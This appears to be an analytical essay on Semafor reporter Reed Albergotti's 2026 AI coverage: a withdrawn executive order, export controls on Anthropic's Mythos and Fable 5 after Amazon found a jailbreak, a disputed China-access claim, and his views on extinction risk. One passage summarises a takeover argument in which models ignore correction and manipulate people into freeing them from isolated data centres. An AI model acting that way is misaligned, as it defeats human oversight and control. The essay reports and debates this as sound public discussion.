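Trump was due to sign an executive order on powerful AI models on 21 May 2026, but called it off hours before the ceremony. Semafor reported that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the venture capitalist David Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop it. It cited an unstated number of "people familiar with the matter", who said the three had won over the accelerationists (people who want AI developed fast and with little regulation) at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. The article includes no response from the three men and describes Sacks only as a venture capitalist, although he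 had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

Musk and Meta soon denied a similar story in The Washington Post. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, the Post had reported that last-minute calls from the same three men convinced Trump not to sign. Musk replied on X that this was false, that he still did not know what was in the order, and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump only afterwards.

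Semafor reported that the men lobbied officials, and did not mention calls to Trump. Meta's reply leaves open whether Zuckerberg or his staff lobbied anyone other than Trump. Musk's reply is harder to reconcile with Semafor's account, because if he does not know what is in the order, as he says, he could hardly have argued officials out of it.

The evidence on Sacks is stronger. Politico, citing a senior White House official, reported that he called Trump on Thursday morning without warning the staff. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, citing the Post, adds that three officials had briefed Sacks on the draft and that he had at first signalled he could accept it. Late on Wednesday he began to worry that a voluntary review could become mandatory in practice. Semafor, the Post and Politico all reported that Sacks intervened. Semafor also named Musk and Zuckerberg,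 which the Post supported but which drew denials.

Other details in Semafor's article held up. The leaked draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, as Semafor had reported. Politico also found that OpenAI's lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the order.

The victory lasted twelve days, until Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, as Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) reported. The order set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The first draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some companies had wanted 14. Semafor had written both that the plans were "put on hold" and that the White House had agreed to "call it off", and the first turned out to be more accurate.

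### The export controls and the China claim

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April 2026, the company released the first one only to selected organisations. On 9 June it released Mythos 5, again to a small group, and Fable 5, which was open to the public. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards.

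Three days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The order reached the company at 5:21 pm on a Friday, according to *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

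Albergotti (2026) reported on 13 June, in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that the White House had imposed the controls "partly over suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed" Mythos. No other outlet had given this reason. He cited one "person familiar with the matter" and said it was unclear how the White House had learned of this, which organisation was involved and how it had gained access. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the controls.

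Most other accounts centred on a jailbreak. Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had told officials its researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that at least five other companies also called the administration. Sacks wrote on X that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. If that is right, the spokesperson's denial and Albergotti's scoop could both be true, because officials could have had a suspicion about China and not told the company.

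The next day, Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Semafor had reported, from "unnamed sources", a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak Amazon found. Albergotti's article, last updated almost a day before Nolan's appeared, treats the suspicion about Mythos and the jailbreak of Fable 5 as separate matters, and it cites one source for the suspicion. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026), published five hours after Albergotti's update, also kept the two apart and added the words "if confirmed". Nolan probably merged them by mistake. The combined account is also less plausible, since a group that had got into Mythos, which had weaker safeguards, would have had little need to jailbreak Fable.

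Albergotti was also unclear about which Mythos he meant. The export controls covered Mythos 5, released that week, but he described a model "launched in April". Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had got into that month's model and used it on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them was a contractor. That breach makes a second one easier to believe, but it is not evidence that a China-linked group was responsible for one.

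The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to Amazon's report and did not mention China. The company had trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. It also tested older and weaker models and found that many could spot the same software flaws that Fable 5 had spotted.

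No official has publicly confirmed the China claim, though Lutnick's letter comes closest. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, described officials' fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. That fear was about future use, and its wording comes from the regulation Lutnick used. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the regulation applies where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Lutnick would have had to invoke that risk whether or not anyone in China had accessed Mythos. He did not explain why the limits were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026).

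Later statements added nothing on this point. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's withdrawal, which referred only to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Semafor's 15 June follow-up, *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026), cited "security concerns" and did not mention China.

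None of this disproves the scoop, since governments rarely discuss suspected espionage in public. But a better filter on Fable 5 would do nothing about intruders in Mythos, and the government still lifted all its restrictions within 18 days, after Anthropic had built the filter and made its promises. Either officials satisfied themselves about China in private or the suspicion never had much influence on their decision.

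### Who was talking, and how readers could tell

Most of the identifiable sources had something to gain. The September story came from officials who resented Anthropic's rules, and the Palantir story came from a Defense Department official while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to sign a contract. Anthropic's side supplied half of the missile story and had just as much reason to shape what people believed. Readers cannot tell who the sources were for the other two articles. The May article reports OpenAI's plans in the states and its support for the order, and attributes the order's collapse partly to two of OpenAI's competitors. The source could have been someone at OpenAI or an official on the losing side in the White House.

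Albergotti's descriptions of his sources became less helpful as the claims became more serious. "Two senior officials" in the Trump administration told readers how many sources there were, how senior they were and where they worked. The "person familiar with the matter" behind the China claim could work for the White House, an intelligence agency, Amazon or a rival AI company, and those people would have very different motives and access to the facts. None of the articles explains why a source needed anonymity.

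The scoops also contain no internal document that supports a central claim. But Bloomberg and Reuters saw Lutnick's letter, and the draft executive order leaked to several outlets, so the terms of both are now much better established than the motives behind them.

Albergotti printed Anthropic's denials, usually quoting enough for readers to see how much the company was denying. He was less careful about attribution in the Palantir story, where he stated the check-in as fact and mentioned the defence official only at the end of the next paragraph. He was more open about the limits of the China article, citing its single source in the first sentence and listing what was unknown soon after. By the next afternoon, Fortune was referring to that one person as "unnamed sources".

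## What Albergotti and the desk have argued about AI risk

Albergotti thinks AI could wipe out humanity but very probably won't, and he usually writes about AI safety as a matter of business and politics. Other Semafor journalists have reported on warnings of extinction or looked for historical parallels, so his view is best read as his own rather than the newsletter's.

### Effective altruism and the OpenAI board

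In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, who returned within a week. Albergotti blamed the turmoil largely on a conflict between the company's for-profit goals and its nonprofit board's safety mission, according to Marketplace's *Why OpenAI’s board fired CEO Sam Altman* (2023).

Semafor also published an article that put much of the blame on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. The writers said the movement's followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". They also said three of the six directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, had "deep ties" to it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent backer of the movement, told Semafor that he now questioned running companies on its principles.

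Lovely replied the next day in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* that the evidence linking D'Angelo to the movement was thin. D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, who funds AI safety research, and sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana. But the movement's online forum had mentioned Toner 87 times, McCauley 24 times and D'Angelo never. The fourth director behind the firing was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. He and D'Angelo had each co-founded a company worth billions, so inexperience could explain the conduct of at most two of the four directors.

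Lovely also noticed that the article mentioned Bankman-Fried's backing of a prediction market popular with effective altruists, but not his investment in Semafor. Semafor had raised money to replace that investment by then, but the article should still have included a sentence disclosing it. Lovely accepted what Semafor wrote about Toner and McCauley, and agreed that the effective altruism movement needed more respect for practical experience.

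Semafor's own reporting soon weakened the theory further. A week after Altman's return, a person familiar with the negotiations told Semafor that the board had not fired him over the risks of OpenAI's technology or the pace of its progress. A senior employee had repeatedly heard that the dispute was not mainly about AI safety. However, a source also said that the directors could not uphold OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit everyone because Altman had not been candid with them. That leaves some truth in Albergotti's explanation, since directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about the company cannot supervise its safety work, but it lends little support to the attack on effective altruism.

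### Extinction and the "black box problem"

Albergotti gave his fullest account of the danger two years later in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025), which discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that companies are training models they don't understand, and that something inside these models makes them behave in ways nobody intended. For now, developers correct this with further training and instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the corrections to fail once a model is powerful enough to ignore them. The model would then pursue some other aim and use up the earth's resources, because, as Soares put it, flourishing people are "not the most efficient solution to almost any problem". They think no kill switch would work, since a model could manipulate people into letting it out of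 even an isolated data centre.

The book made Albergotti think, but he was "still not an AI doomer". He thought extinction was possible but "probably very unlikely", and he complained that there was no way to disprove the thesis. His complaint is fair about the final catastrophe, but researchers can test some of the steps that are supposed to lead there, such as whether more capable models are harder to correct. Being hard to disprove doesn't make a claim improbable, and he gave no other argument for his low estimate.

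He did link to a survey from late 2023 in which nearly 3,000 AI experts gave a median answer of 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction. At least half of them put the chance at 5% or higher, which is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely". The first version of the article had reported that 5% of AI researchers believed the technology would lead to extinction, which made a risk that the typical expert took seriously look like the belief of a small minority. Semafor corrected the error and explained the correction at the foot of the article.

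The article's Room for Disagreement section quotes an anonymous computational physicist who disagrees with Yudkowsky, not with Albergotti. The physicist expects advanced AI to be flawed, especially at tasks nobody designed it for, such as conquering the planet, and argues that an AI that corrects itself by a faulty process may only build more elaborate errors. This is a reasonable objection to the book, whose case Albergotti had already set out at length, but the section includes nobody who argues that his own estimate is too low.

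He was more interested in what he called the black box problem. He accepted the book's description of models as grown more than built, and wrote that the industry wasn't getting much closer to understanding them and might even let AI do more of the growing. But he thought the problem "may be more of a weakness than a danger", because companies were finding the models too unpredictable for any very important use. He expected investment to slow or dry up without breakthroughs, but wrote that the risks might look very different if those breakthroughs came.

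By the spring of 2026 he was describing models that companies could hardly do without. The headlines on his Semafor page included *Companies have already lost control of workplace AI* and *AI tokens may be starting to rival labor costs* (tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge). The summary under the first attributed the loss of control to a "utility-to-risk ratio" that had shifted far towards utility. Another headline called Anthropic's Mythos a "wake-up call", though the summary under it said the change might be less dramatic than some people thought. By his own reasoning of 2025, models this useful should have made him reconsider the danger.

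### Excel and the price of Anthropic's "politics"

Albergotti writes more often about how a concern for safety affects Anthropic's business than about whether the concern is justified. After the Super Bowl in February 2026, he wrote in Semafor that Anthropic had done a "brilliant job" of positioning itself as the "responsible" startup, a message that appealed strongly to corporate customers. He may well be right about the marketing, but he didn't address whether Anthropic is in fact more responsible than its competitors.

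He had been less admiring in September 2025, when he reported the dispute over Anthropic's surveillance limits. In Reed's View, he asked how far a software company should control what its customers do, particularly government agencies. An agency that has Microsoft Office, he wrote, needn't worry about whether it is using Excel "to keep track of weapons or pencils", whereas one that pays for an AI model may find out afterwards that the supplier forbids the use it had in mind.

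The comparison holds for buyers, because agencies need to know what they are paying for and Anthropic's wording was vague. But that justifies clearer terms rather than no terms. The comparison is much weaker as a description of the products. A spreadsheet stores what an analyst has already found out, whereas a language model can read the messages, pick out the suspicious ones and write the report. It can therefore remove one practical limit on surveillance, the number of people needed to do it. Anthropic was not unusual in having such rules, as Albergotti's comparison with OpenAI showed. The disagreement was over how wide the exceptions for the police should be.

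Albergotti's wording already favored one side. He put "safety" in quotation marks when describing the AI safety movement, and he contrasted Anthropic with larger companies, such as Google, that had backed away from enforcing "progressive politics" through their policies. But people who are not progressives also oppose the surveillance of citizens. Anthropic could have replied that, like its competitors, it was setting the terms of its own service.

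Albergotti ended the column by predicting that Anthropic's politics could "eventually" hurt its government business, although the quality of its models protected it for the time being. Anthropic was blacklisted just over five months later, on 27 February 2026, which Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* attributes to the company's limits on surveillance and weapons. Albergotti deserves credit for seeing this early, even if "could" and "eventually" made the prediction hard to get wrong. He was also right that the quality of the models offered some protection, since the military kept using Claude after the ban.

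### The argument about Mythos and Fable

Albergotti's next substantial argument about risk came within hours of the export controls of 12 June 2026. In Reed's View, Albergotti reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Users have found a way to jailbreak every AI model so far, and Fable 5 is unlikely to be an exception.
2. Nobody, including Anthropic, understands how the models work well enough to be certain how they will behave.
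3. So if Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic says, Fable 5 may be too.
4. But Anthropic may be wrong about the danger, in which case the government is overreacting and could hurt the United States in its technology race with China.
5. Anthropic bears some of the responsibility for that overreaction, because it lobbied harder than anyone for the government to take AI's dangers seriously.

The point about jailbreaks is correct but incomplete. Amazon's researchers had already found one, but jailbreaks vary widely in how much skill they take, how much they unlock and how quickly a developer can block them. Anthropic argued in its defence that this one was minor.

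Nobody fully understands the models, but that is true of every large language model, including the many that the government left alone, so it can't show that Fable 5 in particular was dangerous. Developers can also learn a good deal about how often a model misbehaves by testing it, without knowing why it does. Albergotti called the research into the models' inner workings "observability research", though the usual name is interpretability.

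The inference from Mythos to Fable 5 is the strongest part of the argument because the two products used the same underlying model. Albergotti's qualifier "potentially" matters, because safeguards that stop most attackers lower the risk even if a few get through. But far more people can try to get past the safeguards of a public model. He offered no evidence on which effect is larger.

His alternatives also leave out Anthropic's position, which was that the model was dangerous without strong safeguards and acceptable with them. Evidence from the research group Epoch AI also points to a middle position. Its June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the first Mythos model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. So Anthropic had not invented the danger, but a seven-month lead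 suggests that other developers would soon have had similar models, which limits what a ban on one company could achieve.

Albergotti's argument is weakest where it blames Anthropic. Asking the government to regulate AI is different from asking it to bar foreign nationals, including a company's own staff, from two products on a Friday evening, and Anthropic publicly opposed that order. His better evidence was Anthropic's April statement that the consequences of releasing Mythos "could be severe" for public safety and national security. Such a warning from a company about its own product does make it easier for officials to justify drastic action. But if the warning was accurate, Anthropic was right to give it, and blaming companies for such warnings would encourage them to keep quiet.

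Albergotti also raised the possibility that the order was "political retribution" for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which case the safety lobbying had little to do with it. He mentioned this in The News, not in Reed's View, and predicted there that if the order was genuine policy, other labs would face the same restrictions. Developing frontier models would then become unprofitable and, given how many foreigners work on them, perhaps illegal. The controls ended too soon to test either prediction.

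Accelerationists have less reason than safety advocates to object to a column like this one, in which Albergotti worries about losing to China and scolds a company for asking for regulation. But he does not say the models are safe.

### The warnings of September 2026

Calls to slow AI development grew that summer, and many came from inside the industry. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary. On 7 September a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that drew 159 million views and made the risk of extinction central to public discussion.

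Albergotti's competitor Casey Newton (2026) took the warnings seriously in *The AI safety vibe shift*. He granted that AI companies are poor messengers, since people can reasonably suspect them of marketing, shifting blame or wanting rules that suit them, and he understood why most people had dismissed the risk as fantasy. He disclosed at the top of the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

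Semafor's news coverage was neutral. On 10 September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The next day, Albergotti published a column headlined *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*. Taken literally, the headline goes further than anything he wrote in 2025, when he allowed a "non-zero chance" of extinction and expected the risks to change if the technology made breakthroughs. Headlines exaggerate, and this one plays on Franklin Roosevelt's famous line. Still, his public tone had become more dismissive in a year when the models became much more capable and more of the people building them became worried.

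Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on Saturday 12 September, within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development, even if it meant somewhat slower growth. The endorsements don't prove the fears right, and they require little of a lab until they delay a model. But Albergotti also argued in 2025 that there "may not really be a choice" because humanity has never stopped innovating, and the endorsements count against that argument because the companies evidently thought they had a choice.

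A week after Albergotti's column, his colleague J.D. Capelouto published *Fears about technology causing extinction are not unprecedented* (2026), which uses newspaper archives to compare the argument over AI with earlier ones over nuclear power and its regulation. Capelouto acknowledges that the analogy has limits. One part gives the view from 1919, almost two decades before the discovery of nuclear fission.

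The comparison is useful, but it doesn't favour calm over alarm. Governments responded to nuclear fears with licensing, inspections and treaties, which may have helped prevent the worst. Archives are also a limited guide to fears of extinction, because anyone alive to read old newspapers will find that past predictions of human extinction were wrong, however great the danger was.
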